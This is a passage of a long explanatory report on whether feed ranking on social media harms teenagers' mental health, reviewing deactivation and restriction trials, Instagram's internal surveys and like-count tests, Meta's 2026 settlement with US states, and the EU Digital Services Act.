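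Social media may also do harm without a ranked feed. A 2022 study cited by Allcott and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so ranking can't explain that result.

In 2020, Meta's own researchers also worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook, in a project called "Project Mercury". In internal documents quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely after a week off Facebook, and comparing themselves with others less. School districts that are suing Meta say the company then cancelled further research. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), Meta said internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the findings. HackerNoon reports that a staff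 member privately insisted the findings were valid, and that Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Meta's objection is reasonable in principle, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both groups a break, and still found a small benefit. The objection is also a reason to run a better study, and Meta took part in that larger experiment the same year.

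### Shorter breaks and daily limits

Most other trials are much smaller. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a review from June 2026, pooled 35 experiments that restricted social media use among 7,160 participants, mostly of college age. Most of the restrictions lasted one to three weeks. On average, they reduced symptoms of depression by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, and improved well-being by 0.36. The results varied widely between trials.

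The review extrapolates boldly from a few thousand young volunteers to estimate that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) also pooled randomised trials and found a significant effect, but they thought it was so small that it gave "only weak support" for restricting use.

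A 2024 review by Christopher Ferguson covered 27 social media experiments and found no statistically significant effect. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that he had not considered how long the breaks from social media lasted. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* splits Ferguson's own figures by length. The average effect was −0.18 for one-day breaks, +0.02 for one week and +0.20 for several weeks. If people miss their apps for a day but feel better after a month, a single average hides both effects. But the trials also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the results.

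Participants always know whether they have given up social media, so it is hard to rule out that their expectations affected the results. The problem is worse without a random comparison group. In Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues' *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), young adults could choose to take a one-week break, and symptoms of depression fell by 24.8%. Some of them may have joined at a bad time and would have recovered without the break.

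Many people also fail to cut down when a researcher asks them to. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four studies led from Carleton University. In the first three, 644 iPhone users under 30, who had been averaging nearly three hours a day, either carried on as usual or tried to limit their use, generally to 30 minutes a day. Only 10% of those with a time limit kept to it for even one week.

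A fourth study raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders, but more than half of the people given the limit did not keep to it on any of 21 days. Well-being did not improve in any of the four studies. The studies are good evidence that simply asking young adults to use less does not improve their well-being. They are weak evidence about the effects of using less, because so few people cut down.

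### What teenagers told Instagram

Company surveys reached people too young for most of these trials. A court filing made public a presentation by Instagram (2024) on its "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework" (BEEF) survey, which staff ran in June and July 2021. They asked each user in a random sample whether each of five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22, had happened in the past seven days.

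Of respondents aged 13 to 15, 54.1% reported at least one of five problems, compared with 31.2% of those aged 45 or over. The full list of problems would have produced higher figures, but it included app crashes and too many advertisements as well as bullying and sexual advances, so these totals don't measure harm to mental health.

The answers on particular problems are more useful. In the youngest group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. In the same group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls were targets of bullying. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that 19% of young teenagers said they had seen unwanted nude images.

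Feed ranking can't explain all of these harms. Among users of all ages who reported unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said they had received them in direct messages. Ranking is a more plausible cause of unfavourable comparisons. Among people who felt worse about themselves because of a post, 64.9% said it came from a stranger, though that stranger could be a celebrity they had chosen to follow.

The survey also included a holdout group of users who did not get that half-year's safety changes. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The other problems that staff compared did not differ significantly between the groups. This comparison is better evidence of cause than the rest of the survey, though it tests a package of changes and not ranking alone.

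Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, pointed out that the figure for nude images came from users' answers, not a review of posts. The whistleblower Arturo Béjar and a colleague said managers who had built careers on reducing the prevalence of rule-breaking posts were unreceptive to the survey. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Stone denied any conflict between the two kinds of measure and said Meta acts on both.

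Many users can have bad experiences even when harmful posts make up a small share of views. If 0.02% of views go to hate speech, a teenager who sees 1,000 posts a week, all equally likely to be hateful, has an 18% chance of seeing at least one hateful post that week. Surveys also capture bad experiences with posts that break no rule, such as a flattering photograph that makes someone else feel ugly, but they can't show whether the feeling lasted or led to depression.

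### Hiding like counts

People often blame visible like counts for making Instagram users compare themselves with others. In an experiment called "Project Daisy", Instagram hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see how many likes their own posts received. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on leaked documents, gives the answers of about 5,500 younger users after seven weeks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

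| Younger users' answers | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often they compared their likes with others' | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much they cared about their likes | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easily they could tell which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Whether hiding likes would make Instagram better for them | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |

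Hiding like counts for seven weeks made people compare likes slightly less often, but it did not make them feel better overall. A feature can therefore encourage comparison without measurably affecting general well-being. But seven weeks may be too short to change a habit that took years to form.

Teenagers in the test gave 1.0% fewer likes and wrote 2.7% fewer comments, but the number who used Instagram each day did not detectably change. The test reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. In a smaller test on Facebook in Australia, sessions fell by 0.45%. The Harvard paper describes the effects on Facebook's teenagers as positive, but in its table, younger users with hidden counts rated the idea lower (2.94) than those with visible counts (3.20).

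In March 2020, Meta's researchers tentatively recommended hiding like counts on Instagram and called the case for it "a judgment call". They advised dropping the change on Facebook, where few people cared about the problem. The team then considered blocking the Instagram launch because the change had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram launched it in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on, and fewer than 1% did. The company said some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying. The survey supports that explanation, but the documents show revenue also mattered.

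### Time, growth and safety

Instagram's internal milestones for daily use covered the average user and did not include a separate target for teenagers. Other documents, however, show Meta's leaders weighing teenagers' use against safety.

In a 2016 email reported in The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would "probably ruin the product from the start". He wanted the company to be "very good about not notifying" parents or teachers. The email shows that he favoured protecting the product over telling parents while planning the feature, and he had the authority to decide.

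The article takes its title from a private chat in which a Meta researcher compared Instagram to a drug and blamed "top down directives" for the effort to keep people coming back, which is one employee's opinion. The plaintiffs also cite a Meta study in which 55% of Facebook users had "mild" problematic use and 3.1% had "severe" problems. They say Meta published only the 3.1%, as an upper bound. They also say Zuckerberg remarked that 3% of billions of people would still be millions. These figures cover Facebook users in general and don't separate the effects of ranking from those of notifications or other features.

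The Harvard paper, citing CNN, describes two more decisions by Zuckerberg. In 2019 he rejected a proposal, backed by Mosseri and other executives, to disable beauty filters, which alter a user's face in photographs. In August 2021 he turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying, on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained".

The paper concludes that senior leaders' decisions protected commercial interests. The evidence is strongest for like counts, where staff had measured the cost, and for the Take a Break reminder, which Instagram kept off by default because of its expected effect on use. The paper gives no such figures for beauty filters. These disputes concerned features and staffing, so a different value function would not have settled them.

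### Repeated recommendations

Ranking is a more likely cause of harm when a feed keeps showing a user videos about one painful subject. Suppose a girl watches most videos for 8 seconds but videos about dieting for 20. A ranker that rewards viewing time will learn to show her more dieting videos, and each one she watches strengthens the prediction that she will watch more. The software cannot determine whether she keeps watching because she enjoys the videos or because she is worried about her weight.

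Meta's researchers recognised this risk. The Harvard paper lists 70 recommendations from 19 internal studies, and several concern what the software promotes. These include steering people towards other subjects after they have sought out a lot of fashion, beauty or relationship content, suggesting fewer fashion and beauty celebrities to follow, and showing more posts from close friends. These were proposals, and the studies behind them don't establish how much better the changes would make teenagers feel.

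By 2023, Instagram's own figures showed that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had a much larger audience among teenagers than among adults. Ranking may have contributed, but some teenagers also search for such content or follow accounts that post it. In the BEEF survey, 31.9% of users who had recently seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, said they had seen it in their feed or in Stories, and 12.6% in comments.

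Outsiders can study recommendations with test accounts. An auditor registers an account as a 13-year-old's, lingers on sad videos, and then counts the sad videos the platform recommends. To find out what the lingering caused, the auditor also needs a second account, used in the same way except for lingering on, say, football videos instead.

Even a careful audit may not reflect what real teenagers see. A test account that watches every sad video to the end and skips everything else behaves more consistently than almost any person, and it has no friends whose posts compete for space. Auditors also have to decide whether a video about recovering from self-harm counts as harmful. Their results show what the software can recommend, but not how many teenagers get such a feed or how it affects them.

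Test accounts are more reliable for checking whether a safety feature works. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, worked with Béjar and university researchers to test 47 of Instagram's 53 listed safety tools in 2025. Fewer than one in five worked fully, and 64% were largely ineffective or no longer existed. The tests did not measure how often Instagram's ranking repeats a subject.

### The dispute over size and cause

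Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the strongest case for harm, arguing that social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes across the whole population. According to NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, they ask whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager and, separately, whether the arrival of smartphones and constant social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s.

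After Babel's own summary, *Mountains of Evidence*, presents seven lines of evidence on whether social media is safe for adolescents. It says three show direct harm to adolescents, while the other four link social media to anxiety and depression and show benefits from using it less. Direct harms matter even if the average teenager is no less happy, because an app could expose 10% of its users to sexual harassment and still have a tiny effect on average mood.

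Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers doubt that social media explains much of the historical rise. They point out that quitting has small effects and that heavy users are only slightly more distressed than others. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, a 2026 study of 365 adolescents with an average age of about 13, found that no single measure of social media use explained more than about 5% of the variation in symptoms. Even that figure may not reflect an effect of social media, because anxious children may start using it earlier. Allcott and colleagues compared their experiment with standard methods that don't use random assignment and found that those methods were wrong in unpredictable directions.

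Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the quitting trials can't settle whether social media harmed teenagers who joined at an impressionable age, along with nearly all their friends. The trials typically ask adults who have used social media for years to stop for a few weeks while everyone around them carries on. Someone who learned to compare herself with influencers at 13 may still do so three weeks after quitting.

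Suppose using social media lowers each teenager's mood by 0.10 standard deviations, and the loneliness of being the only one offline lowers it by 0.06. A teenager who quits alone gains 0.04, but if the whole school quits, everyone gains 0.10. Felton adds that social media could affect people who abstain in other ways, for example when friends show them posts or pass on their distress.

Felton does not conclude that social media caused most of the rise, and thinks economic conditions plausibly played a part. The argument removes one objection to the theory but provides no evidence for it. The same argument applies to experiments on ranking, because a teenager with a gentler feed still spends the day with classmates whose feeds have not changed.

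A British trial is designed to address part of this problem. According to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*, researchers planned to begin the full study in autumn 2026 with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. *UK teens to have social media curfew in world-first mental health study*, from St John's College, Cambridge, reports that half the school year groups will get a daily limit and a night-time curfew, so many friends will cut down together. An app will apply the limits, which may improve on the poor compliance seen in the Carleton studies. The main outcome is anxiety.

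The trial will test the effect of using less social media, not of changing the feed. To isolate the effect of ranking with a similar design, researchers would have to keep apps, features and time limits the same for every year group and change only the order of posts for half of the groups.

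## How courts and regulators change the trade-off

Courts and regulators have acted without waiting for trials like the British one. Their decisions give some ranking choices legal consequences that no experiment on users would detect.

Suppose a ranking change would bring a platform $40 million in extra advertising revenue from teenagers. Activity rose in the two-week experiment and the change broke no guardrail, so the launch review would normally approve it. The company's lawyers then estimate that the change raises the chance of losing a later lawsuit from 10% to 11%, and that losing would cost $6 billion. The expected gain is

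extra revenue − increase in chance × penalty = $40 million − 0.01 × $6 billion = −$20 million

The company should now drop the change. If the lawyers had put the increase at half a percentage point, the company would expect to gain $10 million and should launch the change. No experiment can check their estimate, so whoever makes it has power similar to the policy team's veto.

A limit imposed by a court is a guardrail that the company can't trade for any amount of revenue. Money the company already owes for past conduct doesn't affect the trade-off, because the company must pay it whichever posts it shows next. A past penalty changes future rankings only if it leads executives to expect another.

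Penalties also arrive slowly. A group of American states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026, while a ranking team has to show results every six months. Unless executives include legal risk in team goals, an engineer has little reason to consider it.

### Juries in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Tennessee

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury that had heard Mark Zuckerberg defend time spent as a proxy for value found Meta and Google liable (Lecher, *Meta to pay $17 billion*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in July that Meta had appealed, so the verdict may not stand (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

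The case concerned one young woman, and its main importance to the companies is what it suggests about thousands of similar claims. If a company faces 3,000 suits that would each cost $5 million to lose, and a verdict persuades its lawyers that the chance of losing each is 20% instead of 10%, its expected cost rises from $1.5 billion to $3 billion. (These figures are invented.)

States can claim much larger sums in a single case. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection laws, according to News From The States.

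Tennessee's attorney general took Meta to trial in July, accusing it of concealing harm to teenagers' mental health. He told the jury that employees had seen the problems in the company's own research but that the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wanted teenagers to have more sessions, not to spend more time in the app, though he admitted that their time had been rising (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Sessions measure retention, so this is a reasonable answer to the charge that Instagram aims for endless scrolling, but a weaker one to the concern that teenagers can't stop checking their phones.

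Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told the same jury that protecting children also protects profits. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in a separate trial in Oakland that Meta had consistently put profit first, and that if users step away it is "not going to make any money". Both could be right about different safety measures. Reducing bullying may keep teenagers on Instagram for years, while a limit on daily use immediately reduces viewing time.

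Hall (2026) reports in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* that Tennessee settled its case. The state was one of 47 that reached an agreement with Meta in August.

### What Meta agreed to pay

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led the Oakland case, which went to trial on 18 August 2026. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On 26 August, a federal judge entered a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

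News reports gave several totals for the settlement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) traces most of the differences to the agreement's exhibits. Ten payments to the states add up to $16.68 billion, of which $11.66 billion is guaranteed and $5.02 billion depends on what Meta's competitors do. Meta also owes $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million for older complaints about sharing Facebook users' data. The total is therefore between about $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion.

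KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* probably leaves out the older data complaints. The $18 billion figure in other reports includes a separate settlement with Texas of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares the settlement with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement equals about 8.5% of that revenue, or one month's worth. But Meta will pay over about ten years, so even the maximum averages less than 0.9% of 2025 revenue a year. The effect on this year's profit is larger, because Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter. Meta's shares still closed up about 1% on the day of the announcement, according to Middle Tennessee State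 University.

Meta had told the court that penalties for the four states in the trial could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible. But even a 1% chance of such a penalty has an expected cost of $14 billion, more than the guaranteed part of the settlement. A company can rationally pay a great deal to avoid a small risk of ruin, so the size of the settlement is weak evidence of how strong the states' case was.

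### What Meta agreed to change

The table draws on PPC Land's account of the agreement and on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). All the requirements concern users under 18.

| Requirement | Details | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours in total across Meta's apps, unless a parent changes it | Indirect |
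| Night block | Midnight to 6am, unless a parent changes it | None |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | None |
| Pauses | After 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, with a notice after 15 minutes without a break | None |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent changes it | Indirect |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Banned | None |
| Content controls | Meta must maintain and improve existing protections, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | Can remove or demote posts |
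| Non-personalised feed | An optional chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | Replaces ranking for those who choose it |

None of these requirements sets a weight in the value function. Meta may still rank a teenager's default feed by predicted viewing time.

The non-personalised feed has the most direct effect on ranking, but only if people use it. Meta must offer it to teenagers soon after identifying a new account and every 90 days after that, unless they turn the reminders off. It can't preselect either answer, and a parent who supervises the account can make the choice. These prompts should help, because few people find and use optional settings. The effect on total use may still be small. In the 2020 trial on Instagram, a chronological feed reduced adults' time by about 10%. If one teenager in ten chose it and cut their time by the same share, teenagers' total time would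 fall by about 1%.

The daily limit could change what Meta gains from ranking for viewing time. Suppose 80 of every 100 teenagers spend 40 minutes a day on Instagram and the other 20 spend three hours. A ranking change that makes them all want to spend 10% longer would add 680 minutes a day in total. With a two-hour limit, the heavy users can't spend any more time, so the same change adds only 320 minutes, less than half as much.

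The limit excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta is not allowed to suggest either once a teenager reaches the limit, but a ranking team could still recommend more long videos earlier in the day, because those videos don't count toward the limit.

Several of the judgment's requirements reverse decisions that Meta's own managers made. Instagram left like counts visible by default after a test in which hiding them reduced revenue by 1%. Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to disable beauty filters. The Take a Break reminder was optional for years, but Meta must now interrupt teenagers with pauses by default. Meta can't use a launch review to reconsider these requirements because a metric has fallen. This is good evidence that the outcome of such disputes depends on who has authority, although outsiders can't tell which changes Meta would eventually have made anyway.

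### Why Meta wants its competitors to accept the same limits

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under similar rules, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and its night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta owes the contingent $5.02 billion only if all three come under such rules and its most profitable competitors owe the states comparable sums.

Meta nevertheless asked TikTok and YouTube to join. Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal, pushing new industry standards* (2026) quotes Meta's open letter, in which the company argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives this some support, since adults who left Instagram spent the freed time on other apps. Paying about $500 million more a year could make commercial sense if Meta expected to lose more than that to competitors that had no such limits. The letter also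 costs Meta nothing if the competitors refuse.

When a rule imposes the same time limit on every company, each can lose less user time than it would by acting alone. The same might be true of hiding toxic posts. Suppose a company that sets a daily limit alone loses 4% of its teenage users' time, half of it to competitors. If every company has the same limit, each still loses some time but stops losing users to the others. A team that could never justify the limit on its own metrics may then find the loss acceptable.

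Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the non-personalised feed, and the first set of time limits will last five years. An independent auditor will check compliance. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC also objects that the settlement doesn't deal with the "underlying data practices". The ranking models use those data to predict a teenager's next action.

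### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The American cases mostly concern past conduct. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for problems in advance. Three of its articles apply directly to ranking:

- Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and how its recommender systems affect them.
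- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests or behaviour.

A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement instead of by date. For example, a platform could show everyone in a country the videos with the most likes that day, regardless of each user's history. Article 38 therefore gives people a way to avoid personalisation, but not necessarily engagement ranking.

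The European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 over what it calls addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission found that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them on "autopilot", and suggested that TikTok change the design of its app. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

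In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. The American settlement leaves infinite scroll in place but interrupts it with pauses.

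The third set of findings, from 6 November, relates most closely to ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

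TikTok tries to limit such repetition with "dispersion" models, which avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that break no rule but may become a problem when someone sees many of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it removes for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

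TikTok could run a better test by turning dispersion off for a small random group of adults and comparing how often people with and without it see, say, five videos about sadness among any 20. It could then weigh this measure against viewing time in a launch review. This could be the DSA's most useful effect inside a company, because an integrity team has a stronger case with a legally required metric than with a general concern.

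The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. Either fine would be close to the guaranteed part of the American settlement, but the company would not have ten years to pay it.

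All three sets of findings are preliminary. The companies can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more. She doubted the Commission would accept small changes from TikTok, because it had already found existing measures such as screen-time limits insufficient.

### Free expression

A government that decides which posts a feed may favour is regulating speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The court expressly left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

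If courts treat feeds ranked purely on predicted engagement differently, a company that runs one may have less constitutional protection than a company that also demotes hoaxes because it considers them harmful. Real value functions combine predicted engagement with judgments about harm, so a judge would have trouble separating the two.

Companies that call ranking their own speech also risk losing the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so the law did not protect TikTok from a claim that it had recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl who then died.

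The settlement avoids much of this difficulty because its time limits and muted notifications apply regardless of what a post is about, and because a company can consent to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose. The difficulty applies more to the settlement's content controls. If Meta fears a penalty for showing teenagers videos about self-harm but faces none for hiding videos about recovery, it has a reason to hide both.

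### Weak proof of causation

A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). Existing experiments don't show how much harm, if any, comes from ranking rather than from the rest of a platform. The legal cases don't show this either, because a verdict about one woman can't establish the effect on teenagers in general and a settlement doesn't determine cause.

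The gap matters less for some claims than for others. A person who sues over an injury has to show that the product caused it. A state that sues over deception mainly has to show that the company misled people about what it knew. Under the DSA, the Commission can penalise a platform for a poor risk assessment without proving that anyone became depressed.

These lower standards let courts and regulators act before the science is settled, but they also make it easier to require the wrong change. In Instagram's own test, for example, hiding like counts did not make young people feel better. Under the settlement, Meta now hides the counts for all teenagers in the participating states, but it still chooses the ranking formula that might show a girl one dieting video after another.

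### The effect on internal research

Tennessee built its case partly on the findings of Meta's researchers. Other companies have probably noticed that Meta would have had less to conceal if it had never asked teenagers about bullying or body image. By the same calculation as for a ranking change, a study that costs $1 million but raises the chance of a $6 billion penalty by half a percentage point has an expected cost of $31 million.

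Meta's lawyers seem to have reasoned this way when they told staff to remove figures on teenagers from the 2023 presentation for Adam Mosseri. In Oakland, Mosseri denied a cover-up and said he was not trying to encourage his team "to hide anything", according to KTVU. Litigation can thus restrict how staff record their findings even when the findings still reach executives.

The calculation changes if the company is willing to act on the results. Suppose a $1 million study has a 20% chance of finding a harm that an inexpensive change to the feed would prevent, and that making the change would reduce the chance of the $6 billion penalty by two percentage points. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.02 × $6 billion, or $24 million. If the study's existence raised the chance of the penalty by only 0.1 percentage points, an expected cost of $6 million, the company should still do the study. Liability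 therefore discourages research most at companies that expect to ignore the findings.

Regulators can also make it riskier for a platform not to study its effects. The DSA penalises platforms that fail to assess their risks. The settlement requires Meta to give its auditor data on how well the pauses work, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 or 90 minutes a day, and the auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general. However, the reporting duties that PPC Land lists mostly concern time limits and age checks. A study of how ranking affects teenagers' moods would still be voluntary, and a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask to see it.
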